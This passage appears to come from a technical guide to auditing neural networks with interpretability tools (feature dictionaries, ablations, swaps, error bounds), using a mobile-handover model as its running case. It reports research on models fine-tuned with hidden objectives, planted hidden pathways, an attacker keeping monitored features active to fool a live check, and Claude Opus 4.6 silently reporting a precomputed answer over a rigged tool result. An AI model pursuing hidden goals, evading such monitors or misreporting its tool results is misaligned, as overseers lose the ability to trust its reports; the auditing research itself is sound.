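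That accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the soft-frozen autoencoder reached 0.88 on a similar test. Telling A3 cases from random text is also much easier than telling a lead of 4 dB from a lead of 2 dB. A stricter test replaced a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

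A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both a password-cracking tool and the Gospel of John, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, although most of them had some recognisable connection with the fact. An A3 comparison could likewise be spread over many neurons, and the auditor would then need to find the whole group.

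The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, compares neurons with other tools on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

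An auditor with a detector for event A3 has plenty of labels, so a trained probe will probably detect the condition better than any neuron. Neurons are more attractive when there are no labels, or when the auditor wants units that stay the same across repeated searches, although retraining the model would still change them.

### Checking a list of features

An auditor who uses a dictionary can test how much the list of features depends on it, first by training several dictionaries with different seeds and repeating the whole search with each. The auditor should compare the features' output directions, the scenarios in which they fire and, above all, the verdicts that the live check gives for the same decisions. Matching features by name or number doesn't work, because each dictionary orders its entries differently. If the auditor trains five dictionaries and all of them have a feature for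 a concept, the auditor can be 95% confident that a dictionary trained with a new seed would have one at least 55% of the time.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen baselines on the same data and comparing them with the real dictionary on each measure separately. In the LTE audit, those measures should include the matching score for each concept and the damage from removing its features. A frozen dictionary shows how much of a match comes from having many directions to choose from, while running the search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much comes from the text alone.

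The quickest check is to count how often each feature fires when its concept holds, which takes one run over the labelled scenarios. The auditor should count separately for fast and slow phones, strong and weak signals, and each prompt template, because an average would hide absorption in one group or a feature that stops firing under one template.

These invented results show how the checks can disagree:

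| Concept | Seeds that find it | AUROC, trained | AUROC, best frozen | Fires when concept holds | Lowest rate in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving signal is weak | 5 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 96% | 93% |
| A3 condition holds | 5 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 90% | 0% (fast phones) |
| Neighbour stronger | 2 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 94% | 91% |

The weak-signal feature is reliable for reading the concept, but random directions match the concept almost as well, so the auditor should not present the feature as a unit of the model found with the dictionary. The A3 feature needs a second feature alongside it to cover fast phones. The feature for "neighbour stronger" does well on every measure except the one that matters for a certificate, because the auditor would have reported "none found" for three of the five dictionaries. The auditor could try a probe or a learned swap for that concept before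 concluding anything about the model.

Bal recommends repeating the checks whenever someone retrains the dictionary, and tying each dictionary to the exact model version it came from. A certificate could then list the dictionary's version beside each feature and report how many of the retrained dictionaries gave the same verdicts in the live check.

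## What removing or swapping a feature proves

A feature that appears in every retrained dictionary may still contribute nothing to the decision. To test whether features contribute, Jiang and colleagues remove them and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall can have several causes, and the auditor has to rule out most of them before concluding that decisions depend on a particular concept.

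### Ways to remove a feature

Let *w* be a direction of length 1 and *h* an activation. Removing the feature replaces its reading, *w*·*h*, with another value, *r*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*r* − *w*·*h*) *w*

Zero removal sets *r* to 0, which projects the direction out: *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*) *w*. Mean removal sets *r* to the average reading over many scenarios, and resampled removal sets it to the reading from a randomly chosen scenario. In the two-slot model, the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the average reading is 0.9 and the random scenario's reading is 0.3, zero removal changes *r* from 2 to 0, mean removal changes it to 0.9, and resampled removal changes it to 0.3.

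| Removal | New reading | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (projection) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Mean | 0.9 | (1.34, 0.12) |
| Resampled | 0.3 | (0.98, −0.36) |

None of these replacements is neutral. Zero is a natural value for a feature that is usually off, but if the readings normally lie between 5 and 7, later layers have never received a zero. The mean may never occur either, for instance when the reading is always 0 or 2. A resampled value does occur, but it may not fit the rest of the activation, and it typically changes the reading √2 times as much as replacing it with the mean does. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed 12 blocks of an image model, using both resampling and the mean. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none.

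For dictionary features, auditors can also subtract only an entry's contribution, which is its activity times its output direction. Jiang and colleagues instead projected out the output directions, which removes more. For the activation (2, 0), where only the serving signal is weak, the entry for "the neighbour is stronger by the margin" is off in the earlier autoencoder, so subtracting its contribution changes nothing. Projecting out its direction gives (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96), which lowers the reading for the weak signal from 2 to 1.28.

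A projection erases the activation along a feature's direction, but a good deal of it can remain when the feature is merely inactive. The removals by Jiang and colleagues therefore differ from the case they are said to reproduce in the paper, in which a model decides while the relevant features are inactive.

To remove several overlapping directions, the auditor first finds perpendicular directions *q*₁, …, *q*ₘ that span the same space, then computes

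*h*′ = *h* − Σ (*q*ᵢ·*h*) *q*ᵢ

In the two-slot model, projecting out any two of the three concepts leaves (0, 0), so the third concept disappears as well. In the LTE model, removing the first layer's 151 aligned features can erase up to 15% of the model's 1,024 dimensions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If removing a feature breaks a decision, the feature was necessary for that decision, at least under that kind of removal. If the network would have decided differently in another scenario, but inserting the feature there produces the same decision, the feature is sufficient in that setting. An auditor who wants to show that handovers follow the A3 condition needs both results.

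Suppose a feature is active on every prompt that asks about a handover, whether or not the A3 condition holds. When the feature is removed, the model can no longer distinguish handover questions and gets those tasks wrong, while its other answers hardly change. The feature is necessary for handover tasks and its effect is specific to them, but it carries no information about which cell is stronger.

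An insertion test would distinguish a feature that carries the outcome of the comparison from one that only tracks the topic. The auditor copies the feature's activation from a scenario where the condition holds into a matched scenario where it doesn't. If the feature carries the outcome, the model's answer will switch to a handover. The topic feature has the same activation in both scenarios, so copying it changes nothing.

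A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary, for example when the model stores the result of the comparison in two places and either one is enough.

### The LTE results

Jiang and colleagues removed all the aligned features at the last layer of their model, and accuracy on the 1,000 held-out tasks fell from 59.2% to 4.2%. When they instead removed the same number of random features, accuracy averaged 46.8% over three draws. They then removed only the 58 features aligned with the handover concept and tested the model on 200 tasks where the concept was present and 200 where it was absent.

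| Features removed | Tasks | Loss, aligned features | Loss, random features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned, last layer | all held-out | 55.0 points | 12.4 points | 4.4 |
| 58 for handover | handover | 96 points | under 2 points | over 48 |
| 58 for handover | other | 8.5 points | under 2 points | over 4 |

At the first layer, removing all the aligned features did only about 2.4 times as much damage as removing random ones. Jiang and colleagues define a concept's selectivity as the drop in performance on the tasks it governs divided by the drop on other tasks. For handover, the drops were 96 and 8.5 points, which gives a selectivity of about 11. The other concepts they report range from about 5 to 13. Event A3 is at the low end because removing its features lowered performance by 100 points on A3 tasks and 20.5 on the others. In Gemma-2-2B, a model from another family, handover's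 selectivity was about 10.

Chance cannot explain the main result. After removal, the model solved none of the 200 tasks, so we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is below 1.5%. The figure for Gemma is similar, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one model.

The selectivity of 11 is less certain. If the loss of 8.5 points came from 17 answers turning wrong and none turning right, its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points, and the selectivity could be from about 7 to 18. The ratio also ignores that the two groups started at different accuracies. The model got 59.2% of all held-out tasks right and 96% of handover tasks, so it averaged less than 59.2% on the rest. If the 200 other tasks were typical, losing 8.5 points meant losing at least a seventh of their correct answers. As a share of correct answers, handover tasks therefore lost at most about seven times as much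 as the others.

A score of 0% also has more than one possible explanation. The concept was present in all 200 handover tasks, so a model that could no longer detect it might have answered every task as if it were absent, which would support the audit. But a model that produced unusable text on these tasks would also score 0%. Reading the model's incorrect answers would show which happened, but Jiang and colleagues report only the accuracy.

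They infer that when the handover features are active and the decision follows them, the decision is based on the handover rule. Removing the features doesn't establish this, because a feature that merely marks the topic would have passed both controls. They report no insertion test.

### What a random control has to match

The random features in the LTE audit matched the aligned ones in number and layer, but may have differed in how often they fired and how much of the activation they accounted for. Only about 300 of the 8,192 dictionary entries at the first layer were in use. If the other layers are similar and Jiang and colleagues drew from the whole dictionary, a random set of 58 would contain only about two features that ever fire.

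Projecting out an unused entry's direction probably removes only a little of the variance in the activations. On average, 58 random directions in 1,024 dimensions account for 58/1,024, or 5.7%, of that variance. Training moves the entries in use towards directions along which activations vary a lot, so 58 features in use might account for 40%. Removing that much would do far more damage, whatever the features represented.

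A fairer comparison would use features that are active but match no concept. The first layer had about 150 of these, nearly as many as it had aligned features. The auditor could pair each aligned feature with an unmatched one that fires about as often and as strongly.

Kousar and Zia match the size of the change directly. They replace the output of one block with its average, which changes the activation by some amount Δ. In a second run they apply a size-matched null, which is the same Δ with its slots shuffled or some of its signs flipped. If Δ is (−1.2, −1.6), shuffling gives (−1.6, −1.2) and flipping one sign gives (1.2, −1.6). All three changes have a length of 2 and enter the network at the same place, but only the original is related to what the block computed. The content effect is the damage beyond what the null does:

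content effect = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real removal

They measured it on 50,000 images in several image models. In the table, content share compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage from removing a block, after correcting for noise.

| Model | Average loss from removing one block | Largest content effect, either sign | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
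| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.19 points | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 1.25 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 8.75 points | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Removing a block therefore did no more harm, on average, than a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. The low content share supports this, though Swin-T's is almost as low. The effects are tiny partly because MambaVision loses so little accuracy when any single block is removed.

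A size-matched null can also do too much damage. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered the score by 10.1 points and the real removal by only 1.4, probably because shuffling puts large values into slots that normally hold small ones. Flipping signs avoids this because every slot keeps its magnitude, but about half the slots then keep their real change.

The number of random draws matters too. The estimated content effect of Swin-T's first block was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 with ten. The LTE comparison used three random sets, so if the aligned set were another random set, it would do the most damage of the four a quarter of the time. With 19 random sets, that chance would be 5%. The gap between 55.0 and 12.4 points looks too large to come from the draw alone, but more draws cannot correct for a difference in variance.

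### When later layers hide a dependence

Removing a feature may have little effect because another part of the network takes over, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose the A3 feature normally adds 3 to the handover score, and a later part of the model adds 2.5 only when the A3 feature is missing. Removing the feature lowers the score from 3 to 2.5, so the decision stays the same. Removing the later part alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the score from 3 to 0, a drop six times the sum of the separate drops. An auditor who removed them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that handovers depend on neither.

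McGrath and colleagues found such backup behaviour in large language models (cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Kousar and Zia found signs of it in MambaVision. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time. Control changes of matched size, applied to the same six blocks together, caused a loss only 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses, even when the blocks in each stage shared one shuffle so that their changes still lined up. The size of the combined change therefore explains only part of the extra loss from removing the blocks together.

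Removing features in groups, as Jiang and colleagues did, makes this error less likely, but it doesn't show which members of the group matter. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimality condition for this, which requires that removing any single component of a proposed mechanism make it perform worse. If the 58 handover features can substitute for one another, every one of them could fail that test even though the model needs the group. The auditor could instead remove all 58 and put them back one at a time, recording how much accuracy each restores.

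### When an edit creates a dependence

An edit can also make a feature look more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three slots. Suppose its input is the neighbour's lead, *x*. The network stores the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes

output = 2 × slot 2 + slot 3

The output is therefore always *x*. No later calculation reads slot 1, and slot 2 is always 0, so only slot 3 carries the lead to the output.

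The next swap exchanges the reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which ignores slot 3. The base scenario has a lead of 1 and the activation (1, 0, 1), and the source has a lead of 5 and the activation (5, 0, 5). The readings differ by 4 × 0.71 = 2.83, so the swap adds 2.83 × 0.71 = 2 to each of the first two slots. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the lead. The output changes this way because slot 1 differs between the scenarios and the edit passes that difference on to slot 2, which the network never does by itself.

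Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, that end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Swapping along that direction should make the model prefer the wrong name, so they measured how much the logit difference between the names fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

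| Activation swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer did not help, yet swapping one direction inside it closed almost half the gap. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so a subspace containing at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions has no effect on the output. DAS can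 exploit the many directions in that subspace.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a search has failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2% of answers. They also note that a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean very little, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This second point hardly applies to GPT-2, because its average logit difference on the task was about 3.5 and the MLP direction shifted it by about 1.6. Makelov and colleagues add that three contributions of that size would be enough to change the answer.

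Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for ignored parts rejects good directions, but their example leaves out a rescaling step. They use slot 3 of the three-slot network, which plainly carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a swap along this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of 0.45. After rescaling, the swap moves the output from 1 to 5. The misleading direction passes the check in the same way, because only one direction affects a single output number. The check therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this small network, but it can in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

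Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could simply learn to return the source's answer. Testing on held-out pairs would reveal this.

The two groups also disagree about what to call an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard a direction like (0.71, 0.71, 0) as a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in the three-slot network, because rotating the slots swaps their roles. But an audit is about how a model reaches its decisions when nobody edits it, and slot 2 never has the value 2 in that case.

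### Unnatural activations and hidden pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that edits often produce activations unlike any the unedited model computes. Suppose an activation has two slots, and its values always lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first slot of (1, 0) with the second slot of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They measured this divergence for DAS, for shifts by a difference of means and for autoencoder reconstructions. An auditor who replaces an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction may therefore move it outside the model's natural range before removing any feature.

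A departure from natural activations does no harm if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above 0. Natural class A inputs produce (0.25, 0, 0) or (0, 0.5, 0). Adding the difference of means to one class B input produces (0, 0, 0.5). The network then gives the expected answer, class A, but through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

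An edit's effect can also depend on context. When Grant and colleagues extended this network, the same edit left the answer at class A when a context value was below 0.75 but changed it to a third class when the value was above 0.75. Without the edit, the network never chose the third class when the context value was below 1. An auditor should therefore repeat each edit across many prompts.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often swaps succeed through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject and to choose "he" or "she". They ran about 1.4 million interventions and counted a success as false if switching off the planted pathway flipped the answer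 back.

Measuring how far an edited activation lay from natural ones did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

They then tested what happens downstream of the edit. They clamped each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision score disappeared as a share of a typical score:

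lost share = (score after the edit − score after the edit with clamping) / typical score

Suppose natural scores are typically 4, a swap produces a score of 3, and clamping neurons to their normal range lowers it to −1. The lost share is the drop divided by the typical natural score, (3 + 1) / 4 = 1, so the swap's effect depended on neurons outside their normal range. When a planted pathway pushed neurons outside that range, this test identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A more complex version of the test helped in some of those cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

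DAS is particularly vulnerable to hidden pathways because it searches for whatever changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes ran through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

In unmodified models, standard interventions rarely showed this problem. At most 0.8% of successful ones depended on out-of-range activity by more than a typical score. The exception was a restricted form of DAS, tested in Qwen2.5-7B, that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the strongest components of the activations. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity. These models had no planted pathways, so nobody can confirm that these 49 successes were false, and self-repair after clamping could distort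 the measure.

The low rate is reassuring only about pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. With planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of false successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range. An LTE auditor could use the clamping test to reject a suspicious insertion, but a pass would not prove that the insertion used the model's normal computation.

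### A mapping that fits any network

Swaps can also mislead when the search for a variable is too flexible. DAS rotates the activation before swapping the variable's value, but a more flexible search could use any one-to-one mapping of activations, including a curved one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that each output can result from some activation at that layer.

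Model B illustrates why. In the recorded drives it hands over exactly when the A3 condition holds, although it uses only the serving signal. A sufficiently flexible mapping could pair the activation for each scenario where A3 fails with the activation for one where it holds. "Swapping the A3 variable" would then mean replacing each activation with its partner. Model B would change its decision every time, as the rule predicts, so the interchange accuracy would be 100%. But the comparison between cells would come from the pairing, and Model B would only be reacting to a weak serving signal.

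Sutter and colleagues found such matches in practice. On the name-completion task, flexible mappings reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in untrained language models with random weights. These mappings also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the complexity of the mapping required is somewhat informative. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

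The proof does not apply if the mapping must be linear, but that requirement assumes the model stores its concepts along directions. An auditor should choose the type of mapping before the search and run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the copy matches the rule about as well as the trained model does, the result is weak evidence about the trained model. Even rotations need this comparison, since some scored 69% on an untrained network in the price experiment with Alpaca.

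### A standard of proof

Inconsistent methods can make findings impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. For an A3 feature, an auditor could fix the following tests before running any of them:

1. Removing the feature breaks A3 decisions much more often than at least 19 size-matched nulls do, and more than removing equally active features that match no concept.
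2. Inserting its reading from a scenario where A3 holds turns a "no" into a "yes", and inserting one from a failing scenario does the reverse. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges does not undo the change.
3. Both results hold for drives, templates and offsets that played no part in finding the feature.
4. The same search on a copy of the model with random weights fails these tests.

Passing removal or swap tests supports the claim only under certain assumptions, which the certificate should state. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score as if it proved the mechanism. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for swaps: the tested parts account for every route to the behaviour, the edit activates no dormant route, and the score reflects the property of interest.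 They want researchers to number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the 30 papers they surveyed, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and other basic details, so they could have missed one. A smaller review searched the main text of ten papers and also found none, but its authors had chosen those papers deliberately.

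The certificate also needs error bounds. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out bounds for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of insertions that produce the predicted answer. If the auditor fixes the number of tests, *n*, in advance, the observed average lies within

√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this takes 738 insertions.

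That bound does not cover an auditor who checks the results after every batch and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. One remedy is to replace *δ* with 6*δ* / (π²*n*²), which adds up to *δ* over all possible values of *n*. The bound then holds at every check, but the same margin takes about 4,200 insertions. Asiaee also gives a method that adapts to how much the scores vary. This method needed 102 tests to certify that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 recover at least 90% of its behaviour on the name task, compared with 1,875 for the simpler bound.

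Auditors also tend to concentrate on cases where they expect failure. Suppose 10% of the planned insertions take their reading from a source scenario close to the A3 boundary. Half of these work and all the others do, so the true success rate is 95%. If the auditor draws 37% of the tests from close to the boundary, the plain average falls to 81.5%. Asiaee's method weights each test by its planned probability divided by its actual one, which is 0.1 / 0.37 for the boundary cases and 0.9 / 0.63 for the others. The weighted average is again 95% in expectation, and the bounds still hold once adjusted for the weights.

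An auditor who tests 12 concepts can apply the Bonferroni correction and divide *δ* by 12. The certificate should also specify how the auditor chose the interventions. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a pruned image network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee stresses that these bounds solve only the estimation problem. With enough tasks, Jiang and colleagues could measure the 96-point loss on handover decisions to within a fraction of a point, but features that only mark the topic could still explain it.

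## Whether the search can show what a model relies on instead of the rule

Model B hands a phone over whenever the phone's serving signal is weak. Suppose the model's A3 features fail every removal and insertion test. The auditor can refuse the certificate, but the operator still has to repair the model, and the repair depends on which cue the model uses instead of the A3 rule. If the cue is a weak signal, the operator can add training drives in which the signal is weak and no neighbour is stronger. Those drives would not help with a model that had learned to hand phones over at rush hour.

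A search for the rule's concepts can identify such a cue only if the cue has its own detector. The LTE library happens to include detectors for five bands of signal power, so an auditor of Model B who removed each concept's features in turn could discover that handovers depend on the weakest bands. The library has no detector for the time of day, so an audit of the rush-hour model would find the A3 features idle but could not identify what the model relies on instead.

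### What the live check reports

The live check that Jiang and colleagues propose has three outcomes. When A3 holds, a decision is normal if the A3 features are active and the phone changes cells, a shortcut if they are inactive, and a routing failure if they are active but the phone stays. When A3 fails, the library's separate concept "A3 not triggered" holds, so its features should be active and the phone should stay. Some conditions have no opposite in the library, so if a model acts when one of them fails, the check may have no features to read for that decision.

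Neither alarm identifies what the model used. "Shortcut" covers every basis for a decision other than the listed features, including the rule itself if the model computes it somewhere the search missed. A routing failure can also be a sound decision. For instance, the network may keep a phone on its current cell when A3 holds because the neighbouring cell is full, but a library without a concept for load cannot represent that reason.

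Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to act on the alarms. In monitoring mode, the operator tracks the share of shortcuts and routing failures in a sliding window of recent decisions and gets an alert when that share exceeds a set tolerance. In gating mode, the check blocks each flagged decision and the network falls back on the standard's ordinary logic. The models they have in mind act within ten milliseconds to one second. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of gating on a real platform.

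### How a sound decision can look like a shortcut

In this invented example, every prompt in the search lists the serving cell before the neighbour. The auditor finds a feature that carries the A3 comparison and passes every test on those prompts. But when the neighbour comes first, the model makes the same comparison with a different feature, which the search missed.

A live log then shows the neighbour cell first, at −91 dBm, and the serving cell second, at −95 dBm. The required margin is 3 dB. The model compares the two cells, finds that the neighbour is 4 dB stronger, and hands the phone over, as the rule requires. The listed feature is inactive, so the check wrongly reports a shortcut. In gating mode, the mobile network would discard the model's decision and use its ordinary logic, which might make the same decision.

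Even a fairly complete list of features can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose A3 holds in 10,000 decisions a day. The model ignores the rule in 100 of them, and the check flags all 100. The model follows the rule in the other 9,900, but in 5% of those it uses a feature missing from the list. The check wrongly flags these 495 decisions too, so only about 17% of the 595 alarms are genuine.

The operator might set the tolerance at 7% to avoid a permanent alert. If genuine shortcuts then doubled to 200 a day, the total would rise only to 690 alarms, or 6.9%, too few to trigger an alert.

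The real figures could be better or worse. Jiang and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure how often decisions on real traffic are shortcuts or routing failures, and how often those decisions are also wrong. Without knowing how often they are wrong, an operator cannot tell how many alarms to expect for each real fault.

Updates make the alarms harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can change the listed features, and repeating the search and the removals after every update takes a lot of work. An easier option is to compare the old and new models' activations as a whole, for instance with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Jiang and colleagues warn that this measure can stay high while the few listed features change, so the auditor also needs to test those features directly. Without that test, a rise in alarms after an update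 could mean that the model no longer follows the rule or that it follows the rule through altered features.

An attacker who knows the list could cause the opposite error by keeping the listed features active while the model decides on another basis, and the check would pass every such decision. Repeating the removals on a sample of recent traffic might expose this, but nobody has measured how much harder that would make the attack.

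### Known and unknown concepts

To identify a cue that has no detector, an auditor needs a method that finds concepts without being given them. Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders for this use, but cite evidence that they do worse on known concepts. That evidence includes the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts. In the latter, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept.

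The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept. Researchers have used autoencoders to find which concepts predict engagement with news headlines or the partisanship of speeches in Congress. They have also used them to find what a language model represents while it adds numbers, or after it writes the first line of a poem. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, that a researcher may not know predicts clicks on a headline.

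An auditor could take only the decisions that the live check classified as shortcuts and rank the features that match no detector by how well they predict a handover in those decisions. The texts that activate the top few features would suggest what those features carry. Once the auditor has written a detector for the suspected cue, the cue is a known concept, and a probe or a swap is probably the better way to test it.

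### Comparing a model with a reference panel

Most unmatched features will be harmless, such as those for punctuation or the layout of a log. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) narrows the search to features that a panel of other models lacks.

1. They train one dictionary on the activations of several reference models reading the same text. Each entry has a single activity, but a separate output direction for each model.
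2. They run the reference models and the audited model on new text, and fit a linear map *D* from the entries' activities, *z*, to the audited model's activation, *h*.
3. They subtract the result and train a second dictionary on the remainder:

remainder = *h* − *Dz*

The first dictionary needs interpreting only once, because step 2 reuses it for every new model. The second, which Wu and Che call the residual dictionary, holds structure that the panel's features could not reconstruct.

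They worked with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then used each atlas to audit the model left out of it. To know what each audit should find, they fine-tuned three hidden objectives into each audited model: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

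Wu and Che ranked the residual dictionary's entries by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three with different random seeds on each of Mistral and Qwen. In comparisons run only on Mistral, the best match ranked 12th in an ordinary autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six directions lowered the rate of each planted behaviour from 100% to 0% in both models, although Wu and Che caution that such edits can make answers generic.

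An auditor willing to read 20 features would have found the objective with any of the three methods. The greater limitation is that the ranking depended on transcripts in which the model already showed the objective, so anyone who read them could have noticed the dessert advertisements without a dictionary.

A second finding, about political framing in Qwen, cannot be checked against a known answer. The residual dictionary contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Suppressing this cluster cut refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another from 100% to 42%. The control prompts were about subjects like mathematics and recipes, so they could not show whether the edit affected political answers in general. An automated grader scored the results.

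Wu and Che present this cluster as a difference from four Western-trained models, and the difference might not appear with a different panel. Leaving Qwen out of the panel raised the unexplained share of its activations from 53% to 73%, but leaving out Mistral raised Mistral's share by more, from 35% to 59%. The case that Qwen is unusual therefore rests on how much its predictions were disturbed when its activations were replaced with the atlas's reconstruction. The disturbance was about seven times as large when Qwen was outside the panel as when it was inside.

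If every model in the panel shares a shortcut, the atlas reconstructs it and the remainder contains no sign of it. The search could miss Model B's shortcut even if the panel's models follow the handover rule. Those models also represent the serving signal, because they need it for the comparison. Model B differs in what its later layers do with that signal, so it may have no feature that the others lack.

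### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words instead of as a list of dictionary entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
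2. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that give a small squared error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another model. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

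In one case that resembles an audit of a rule, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, and the system prompt told the model to report results accurately. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that value instead of the tool's output.

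Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the answer with gradients and dictionary features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. They had already found the fault through automated tests of behaviour, and the internal evidence added an account of what the model relied on.

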